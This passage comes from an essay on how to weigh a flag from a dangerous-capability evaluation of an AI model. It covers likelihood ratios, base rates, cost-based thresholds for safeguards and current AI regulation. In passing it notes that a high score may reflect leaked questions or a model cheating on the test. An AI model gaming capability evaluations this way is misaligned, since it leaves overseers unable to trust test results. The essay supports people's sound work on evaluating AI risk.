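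Suppose that the imaginary test flags 5% of models far below the threshold and 30% of models just below it. If four in five harmless models are far below, the overall false-positive rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30%, or 10%, and the likelihood ratio is 9. But a reader may think that the new model, if it is below the threshold, is probably just below it. With the weights reversed, the false-positive rate is 25% and the ratio is 3.6. The likelihood ratio is supposed to be free of priors, but here it depends on a kind of prior about how far below the threshold a harmless model is likely to be. Even if the reader and the evaluator agree on every measured rate and on a prior of 10%, after a flag the evaluator thinks the model is 50% likely to be dangerous and the reader thinks it is 29% likely.

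Lund and Iyer would let experts keep using likelihood ratios, but want them to state criteria for a reasonable statistical model, calculate the ratio under the models that meet those criteria, and publish the resulting range. The experts would then repeat this with stricter and looser criteria.

Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*, said this criticism attacks a straw man. They agreed that jurors must form their own ratio, and knew of nobody who had ever recommended otherwise. A juror hears the expert's explanation and the cross-examination, then accepts, rejects or adjusts the expert's ratio. Gittelson and colleagues also denied that there is a true ratio from which the expert's might deviate, because a probability describes what a person knows. They worried about the criticism's practical effect, since somebody had raised it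 in an Australian case eleven days after it appeared.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Gittelson and colleagues call it good practice to test how far a ratio depends on its assumptions, and ENFSI recommends it. But much of their reply relies on experts being cross-examined in court. Readers of a system card can't question the evaluator, so if it doesn't mention that most of the harmless models were far below the threshold, they will take 9 as the answer. Lund and Iyer's case for publishing a range is therefore stronger for AI evaluations than for the trials they had in mind. In the example, the evaluator should give separate false-positive rates for models just below the threshold and models far below it, and let readers decide how to weight them.

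### What readers make of a likelihood ratio

A more practical objection is that people don't understand likelihood ratios. In *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025) reviewed 17 papers that tested this, mostly with members of the public. In many of the experiments, people gave their odds before and after seeing the evidence. Dividing the later odds by the earlier ones gives the likelihood ratio they had in effect used.

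People given a likelihood ratio nearly always updated less than it warranted. Those who read that the evidence was a million times more probable under one account often behaved as if the ratio were below 10. The gap is narrower for weaker evidence. When Nance and Morris gave people from a jury pool a ratio of 25, the typical person behaved as if it were between 4.5 and 9. Adding a chart that converted priors into posteriors did not help, with the typical ratio then between 4.1 and 5.4. Some of this caution may be sensible, because people may doubt the expert or the method. People updated more on the same ratio when it came from DNA than from a shoeprint.

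People may also treat ratios as simply "small" or "large". In an experiment by Ribeiro and others, participants gave about the same answers for ratios of 5 and 55. Their answers for 550, 5,500 and 550,000 were higher, but about the same as one another. If readers of AI evaluations react similarly, they will hardly distinguish a test with a ratio of 9 from a much better test with a ratio of 50.

Numbers convey weak evidence better than words do. Martire and colleagues found that 64% of people who were told the evidence gave "weak or limited" support to the prosecution treated it as evidence for the defence. The share fell to 32% when people also saw the whole scale, and to 13% when they saw a number instead of words. An evaluator who followed ENFSI's scale and described a flag from the imaginary test as "weak support" might therefore convince many readers that the model was safer than they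 had thought. The Regulator's phrase, "slightly more probable", may avoid this, but none of the 17 papers tested such wording.

At least in some experiments, people are more prone to the prosecutor's fallacy when they are given numbers. Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, showed people two fallacious readings of the evidence, one of which treated the likelihood ratio as the odds that the DNA was the defendant's. Of those who had received a likelihood ratio, 86% accepted at least one of the readings, compared with 26% of those who had received only words. Morrison and colleagues suspect that many people agreed with whichever sentence looked most like the one they had read. When Nance and Morris let people give their own estimates, only 8% of those who had received a ratio gave the answer the fallacy would produce.

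Explaining what a likelihood ratio means seems to help people only a little. Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025), in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, showed people a video of an expert's testimony with or without an explanation of the ratio. Of those who heard the explanation, 3% revised their odds by the stated ratio, compared with 0.7% of the others. The prosecutor's fallacy appeared in 13% and 17% of answers, respectively. The researchers did not consider this convincing evidence that the explanation worked.

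These percentages leave out apparent matches by people who started from even odds, because the correct answer and the fallacious one are then the same number. The expert's explanation opened with an example that used even odds, which may have taught some people the fallacy. Morrison and colleagues therefore recommend examples with other priors. The model report likewise leaves out the 50% row, because a reader who saw a likelihood ratio of 9 next to posterior odds of 9 to 1 might well conclude that the two always match.

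The meta-analysis cited by Weber and colleagues found that people find counts easier than probabilities. But a statement such as "of 1,000 models like this one, the test would flag 90 dangerous ones and 90 harmless ones" depends on the assumption that 100 of the 1,000 are dangerous. An outside tester can therefore write such statements only for stated priors, with one statement for each row of the table.

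Even the counts of known cases can mislead, because the tester chose the proportion of dangerous models among them for convenience, and it doesn't reflect how common dangerous models are. The model report mentions nine flagged models above the threshold and two below it, so a reader could easily conclude that 82% of flagged models (nine in eleven) are dangerous. That would be right only if a third of the models people test were dangerous, as a third of the thirty known cases were.

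The most important readers of a positive result are safety teams, executives and regulators, who may interpret it better than the public would. In a study by Taroni and Aitken, students of forensic medicine accepted fallacious statements 69% of the time, and criminal-justice professionals still accepted them 15% of the time.

### When nobody knows the error rates

For now, most evaluators could not fill in the model report because they have a score and a mark but no record of how often the procedure is wrong. Any ratio they published would be a guess.

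Forensic bodies differ on whether experts should report a number based only on experience. ENFSI allows scientists to base probabilities on experience if they express them as numbers and can justify them. If they still can't assign a likelihood ratio, they should not evaluate the finding. The Forensic Science Regulator says that an expert who has only experience to go on should use the words on the verbal scale instead of a number, state that the conclusion rests solely on experience, and warn that other experts are likely to differ.

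Some evidence supports the stricter rule. Morrison and colleagues cite a study in which handwriting experts estimated how common certain handwriting features are and were wrong by 20 percentage points on average. If a test has 90% sensitivity and an evaluator believes its false-positive rate is 10% when it is really 30%, the evaluator will calculate a likelihood ratio of 9 when the true ratio is 3. Gittelson and colleagues object that restricting likelihood ratios to cases with plenty of data lets experts abandon logic whenever data are scarce. That is a fair warning, but an expert can consider both accounts without reporting a number for each.

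An evaluator without error rates can still report facts. The Regulator distinguishes between "I found none of the material", which is a fact, and "None of the material was present", which may not be. Similarly, an evaluator can report as fact that "Model X scored 0.84, and we had set the mark at 0.80", but "Model X has dangerous capabilities" is a conclusion. The evaluator should add that nobody has measured how often models below the threshold reach the mark, so the strength of the evidence is unknown. It can also list possible explanations for the score, such as real ability, leaked questions or cheating, without implying how probable each one is.

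Readers can then use their own prior to work out how accurate the test would have to be. With a prior of 2%, the likelihood ratio must be at least 49 for a flag to make danger at least as likely as not. Since sensitivity can't exceed 100%, the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the false-positive rate. A ratio of 49 therefore requires a test that wrongly flags no more than about 2% of harmless models. Anthropic's virology questions with images flagged even the Claude models that the company had cleared, so a reader who starts at 2% has no good reason to think that a flag from a test like this makes danger more likely than not.

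## When is a flag enough to act on?

A developer can have good reason to act on a flag even when the model is probably not dangerous. People leave a building when the fire alarm rings, although most alarms are false, because ten minutes outside is a minor inconvenience and a real fire could kill them. How probable the danger must be before a developer acts depends on how much harm would come from acting on a false flag and from ignoring a true one.

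### The action threshold

Let p be the posterior probability that the model is dangerous. Let C_false alarm be how much worse it is to act against a harmless model than to leave it alone, and C_miss be how much worse it is to leave a dangerous model alone than to act. "Dangerous" still means above a capability threshold, so C_miss is an average over everything that might follow, including the likely case in which nobody uses the model to do harm.

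The expected costs are:

acting: (1 − p) × C_false alarm

not acting: p × C_miss

Acting is better when its expected cost is lower, which rearranges to:

**act when p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)**

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm (an invented figure), the developer should act when the probability of danger is above 1/51, or about 2%. A flag from the imaginary test raises a prior of 2% to 15.5%, which is enough to act on, but it raises a prior of 0.1% only to 0.9%, which is not. A developer who assumed a 50/50 prior in both cases would get 90% and act each time.

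The same rule, written in odds, shows when the test is worth running. The developer should act when the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio exceed C_false alarm / C_miss, here 1 to 50. A flag multiplies the odds by 9, which is enough to act on if the prior is above 0.22%. A clean result divides them by 9, which still leaves them above 1 to 50 if the prior was over 15.3%. So the result changes the decision only for priors between 0.22% and 15.3%. The developer should do nothing below that range and act above it, whatever the test finds.

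A prior of 50% is far outside the range. Someone who starts there and accepts these costs will act even after a clean result, because it still leaves a 10% chance of danger, so the test can't change their decision.

For a new top Claude model, the range of priors suggested earlier for Anthropic's lower biological threshold was 60% to 95%. If missing a dangerous model at that threshold is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, Anthropic is right to apply the safeguards without waiting for a decisive test. For the higher threshold, the range was 2% to 20%, and the test result usually determines whether to apply safeguards.

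### Does a 50/50 prior err on the side of caution?

The best defence of the 50/50 prior is as a precaution. Nobody knows the base rate and a miss could be catastrophic, so evaluators should prefer a prior that makes them act too often rather than too rarely. A fixed prior is also harder to manipulate than one chosen case by case, because a developer who wants to release a model can always find reasons for a low number.

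Using a 50% prior as a form of caution hides how much caution is being applied. If the right prior is 2%, using 50% multiplies the odds of danger by 49, which has the same effect on the decision as treating a miss as 49 times as bad as it is. An evaluator who believes that a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm then acts as if it were 2,450 times as bad. That figure rises to about 50,000 if the right prior is 0.1% and falls to 5.6 if it is 90%.

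The 50/50 convention adds the most caution where danger is least likely and removes caution where danger is likely, which is strange for a precaution. Suppose a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, so the developer should act when the chance of danger is above 20%. In the earlier example of a cleared model with a 90% prior, the true chance of danger is 50%, so the developer should act. With a 50/50 prior, the developer would calculate a 10% chance and release the model.

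Caution belongs in the weights given to misses and false alarms, where other people can see it and object. If a regulator announces that a miss counts as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, developers can't quietly adjust that number.

A defender of the 50/50 prior can answer that the consequences of acting or not acting are as hard to estimate as priors, and this is largely true. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey gives a rough starting point. Its median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 1.5%, or 0.4% with safeguards and compulsory DNA screening, a difference of at least 1,100 expected deaths a year. But some of that reduction comes from screening, which no AI developer controls, and restricting one model prevents little if others are equally capable. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

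Since the decision depends on the prior odds multiplied by the cost ratio, a tenfold error in either distorts it equally. Moving caution from the prior into the cost ratio doesn't reduce uncertainty, but it lets evaluators revise the prior as evidence arrives without also changing how much weight they give to a catastrophe. It also leaves that weight to be set by people with some authority to do so.

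It also helps to work backwards. After a flag at a 2% prior, acting is right if a miss is more than 5.4 times as costly as a false alarm. People who disagree about whether the ratio is 50 or 500 can still agree to act. At a 0.1% prior the ratio must exceed 111, and those same people now have a real disagreement, which they would have to settle before acting. (An extreme cost has the same defect as an extreme prior. Someone who counts a miss as a billion times worse than a false alarm will act against nearly every model, tested or not.)

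### Test again before blocking

So far "acting" has meant a single choice, but a developer can respond in several ways, each with its own action threshold. The cost ratios below are invented.

| Response | How many times worse a miss is than a false alarm | Probability of danger needed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the test or run a stronger one | 500 | 0.2% |
| Add temporary safeguards | 50 | 2% |
| Delay release, or admit only vetted users | 4 | 20% |
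| Block the model | 1 | 50% |

The probability needed to justify a response rises down the table, partly because the later responses have greater downsides and partly because they add less when milder measures are already in place. If safeguards have removed most of the risk from a dangerous model, a block can remove only the remaining risk.

If a model has a 2% prior probability of having the dangerous capability, a flag raises that probability to 15.5%, which is enough to justify stronger testing and temporary safeguards but not a delay. A flag on a model with a 0.1% prior still justifies a second test. A developer who assumed a 50/50 prior for both models would put the probability at 90% after a flag and block both.

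Suppose the developer runs a second test that is independent of the first and also has a likelihood ratio of 9. Of 1,000 models with a 2% base rate, the first test flagged 18 dangerous ones and 98 others. The second flags about 16 of the 18 and 10 of the 98. A model that both tests flag therefore has a 62% chance of being dangerous, which is high enough to block it according to the table. If the second test clears the model, the two results cancel and the probability returns to 2%.

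A second test helps only if it can be wrong for different reasons from the first. In the earlier example of two tests that share leaked questions, two flags would give about a 23% probability that the model has the capability, instead of 62%. After a flag from a set of written virology questions, a laboratory trial is a much better second test than another set of written questions.

Requiring two flags lowers the false-positive rate from 10% to 1%, but it also lowers the share of dangerous models caught from 90% to 81%. It therefore makes sense to add safeguards after the first flag and keep them while the second test runs. A developer can't take back a model once people have downloaded it, but it can lift safeguards later if the model turns out to be harmless.

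The European Union's code of practice for AI developers has a similar sequence. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers run light tests, such as automated ones, at set points in a model's life, and the results can trigger a deeper assessment. One of the code's example safeguards is to release a model to vetted users first and widen access as monitoring allows.

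Strong second tests take time. Under the code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but the laboratory work in the trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks, which is longer than the gap between some recent Claude releases. A developer who waits for such a trial before adding any safeguards will usually get the results too late.

### What the two mistakes cost

The harm from a false alarm depends heavily on which safeguards it triggers. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it could apply the protections first used for Claude Opus 4 at reasonable cost to the company, but warned that this might not hold at higher levels. It cited a RAND report on protecting a model's files from theft, in which the security standard against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". A false alarm at that level could stop a harmless model altogether, so requiring that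 standard ought to take stronger evidence than requiring a set of filters.

Much of the harm from a false alarm falls on other people. Filters that block help with weapons also block some questions from vaccine researchers, which is presumably why the EU code encourages methods that reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". A false alarm can also delay medical research by keeping a harmless model from researchers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains that he moved from biology to AI because he expected AI to be the most effective way to speed up the search for treatments. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has a commercial reason to stress the benefits, but the loss is real if the withheld model could have helped find a treatment.

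False alarms also make people less willing to believe the next warning. In the example with a 2% base rate, an evaluator who assumed a precautionary 50/50 prior would have reported each of the 116 flags as 90% likely to be right. People would have expected about 104 of the flagged models to be dangerous, when only 18 were. If anyone checked, evaluators would lose credibility, and people could more easily dismiss the next true warning.

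People are more likely to judge flags by whether a catastrophe has followed, which is a poor test. By the survey's figures, one year without a major epidemic should lower the odds that a model as capable as top virologists exists by only about 1%. If several models are flagged and no catastrophe follows, many people will think the flags were false alarms, even if every flag was correct.

Precautionary safeguards can also make a warning less persuasive to others. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a capability threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act. But it was unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold, which left it with what it called "a weak external case" for action across the industry. A company can adopt safeguards on its own because of a 15% chance of danger, but it will struggle to persuade its competitors to do the same.

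Misses are rarer than false alarms but can be far worse. The harms evaluators worry about include mass death, and some can't be reversed. A miss is also worse when the developer publishes the model's files, because users can then remove the safeguards and the developer can't withdraw the copies.

The developer deciding whether to release a model bears the loss from a delay if the alarm is false, but shares the harm of a miss with everyone else. Suppose a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm for society, and the developer bears all the harm of a false alarm but only a tenth of the harm of a miss. For the developer, a miss is then only 5 times as bad as a false alarm, so its threshold for acting is 16.7%, compared with 2% for society. A flag that implies a 15.5% chance of danger would justify action for society but not quite for the developer, even if both agree about the test and the prior.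 This is a good reason not to leave the threshold entirely to developers, although they don't always follow this logic. Anthropic, for example, has added safeguards on weak evidence more than once.

### What the law requires now

Neither of the two main sets of rules states how probable danger must be before a developer has to act.

The EU code is a voluntary way of complying with the AI Act's duties for the most advanced models. Developers who sign it must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but the estimates may be qualitative, such as "unlikely" and "high". They must also define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, and explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. They may proceed only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise they must take steps such as withholding, restricting or recalling the model, add safeguards, and assess the risk again.

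The code puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to justify the conclusion that the risk is acceptable. A weak or unclear flag can therefore hold up a release even if nobody has proved that the model is dangerous. The code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks on which the scientific data are still too poor for a complete assessment.

It expresses that caution through a separate safety margin, which developers apply when they decide whether the risk is acceptable, rather than by raising the probability estimate. The margin must allow for tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability and for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". The second condition comes close to requiring error rates, which developers don't seem to publish. Keeping the margin separate from the estimate is right, but a developer can still hide a great deal by describing both only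 in words.

The code has a rule that works like a prior. A developer can skip outside evaluation for a model that scores no higher than an accepted reference model on light benchmarks, provided there is no other reason to expect more risk. The model starts with a low probability of danger because of what people already know about the reference model.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, concerns any "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives no probability at which a risk becomes material. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they set thresholds, test against them and apply safeguards. The state's attorney general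 can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but the law gives no official the power to block a model.

A flag therefore has legal consequences in California mainly through the developer's own promises. A company must act on an unclear result if it promised safeguards unless it can rule danger out, but not if it promised them only once a model has clearly crossed a threshold. In the second case, the company may have broken no rule even if the model later turns out to be dangerous, which gives developers a reason to promise less. Developers may also change the framework, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

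The penalty is also small. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so one violation costs at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, which may be less than a short delay would cost. A California State Assembly committee analysis called the bill a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) treats the law as unfinished, with California still deciding how to implement it in November 2026.

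### Who should be able to block a model?

Amodei wants legislation to go further. His essay of November 30, 2026 proposes five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of progress at the frontier. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

Under the testing plan that Parekh (2026) describes in *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay, government agencies or outside testers they license would examine the strongest models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could then block a release or even an internal training run. In September, Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies use for research, but he now prefers to block models that reach a capability threshold without matching safeguards. He asks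 for a defined administrative process so that officials don't make arbitrary or secret decisions.

The proposal would let a test result trigger the most disruptive response, so it needs the strongest evidence. With the table's invented figures, one flag from a test with a likelihood ratio of 9 would justify a block only if the prior was at least 10%. A flag from a second, independent test with the same ratio would lower that minimum to about 1.2%. The speed limit could leave time for a second test. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. That is long enough for an eight-week trial, although the wait is meant to address a different danger. The article also reports that Anthropic recently delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, so companies can evidently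 survive some delay.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", or rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argues that big laboratories with a single family of models can afford the fixed costs of compliance, but that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had raised a related suspicion about Amodei's September essay, because Anthropic was leading the race Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to go public.

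Base rates support Sacks on the small models. If one in 2,000 is dangerous, running the imaginary test on 2,000 of them would raise about 200 false alarms and probably catch the one dangerous model. VandeHei and Allen note the usual reply, that people can download small models and customise them until few guardrails remain. That makes a miss worse, but a flag on such a model would justify action only if a miss were more than 222 times as bad as a false alarm.

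The objection is much weaker against a rule limited to the frontier. SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply only to large developers. The EU presumes that its rules cover models above 10²⁵. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to those rules, but warned that hundreds of models could pass that threshold within a few years. Such thresholds work as crude priors, because legislators are judging that smaller models are too unlikely to be dangerous to be worth the cost of testing. They will have to revise that judgement as small models improve.

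Giving the decision to officials would correct the developer's bias but might introduce the opposite one. The public will blame an official who lets a dangerous model through, but will rarely hear about a treatment that a harmless model would have helped to find if the official hadn't blocked it. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, objects that the government's power to sanction AI companies already has few clear limits and could threaten protected speech. OpenAI's leaders published an essay on the same day as Amodei, calling for shared limits that rise only as companies prove their safeguards. According to Parekh, the essay names no government role or means of enforcement, which avoids the problem of official power but leaves the companies' incentives unchanged.

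The US government may already have some of this power. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a "de facto" licensing system for AI models that followed an executive order in June. As of mid-October, the administration had not published the framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered. Outsiders cannot estimate how often an unpublished rule would stop a harmless model, or check whether the officials applying it started from a sensible prior.
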